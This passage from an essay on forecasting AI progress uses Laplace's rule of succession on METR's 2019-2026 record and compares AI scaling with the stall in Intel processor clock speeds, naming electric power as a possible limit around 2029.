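chance that it also happens in each of the next k years = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

METR's record shows seven years of progress, from 2019 to 2026. Laplace's rule of succession then gives an 89 percent chance of progress next year (8/9), but only 62 percent for five years in a row (8/13) and 44 percent for ten (8/18). So the record is good evidence about 2027 but weak evidence about the 2030s. The failed predictions of a plateau shouldn't each count as extra evidence, because they all failed for the same reason, that progress continued.

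The rule also assumes that each year is like the last. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a measured limit applies to one model on one date, and that later models have often passed such limits within months. They add that the trend could still stop.

Computer processors had a similar period of rapid improvement. Between 1994 and 2002, the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chips rose about 30-fold, to 3 gigahertz, and the company expected to reach 10. Anyone who predicted that speeds would level off during those years was wrong. In 2004, Intel canceled a 4-gigahertz chip, and two decades later the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 gigahertz. Computers kept improving because engineers put several processors on each chip, much as AI developers turned to reinforcement learning when larger models improved less than they had hoped.

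The plateau in chip speeds was foreseeable from physics, though not from the chart of past speeds. In 2001 the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger warned that chips on the same path would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. For AI, the closest equivalent to this heat limit is electric power, which could start to limit the largest training runs around the end of 2029.
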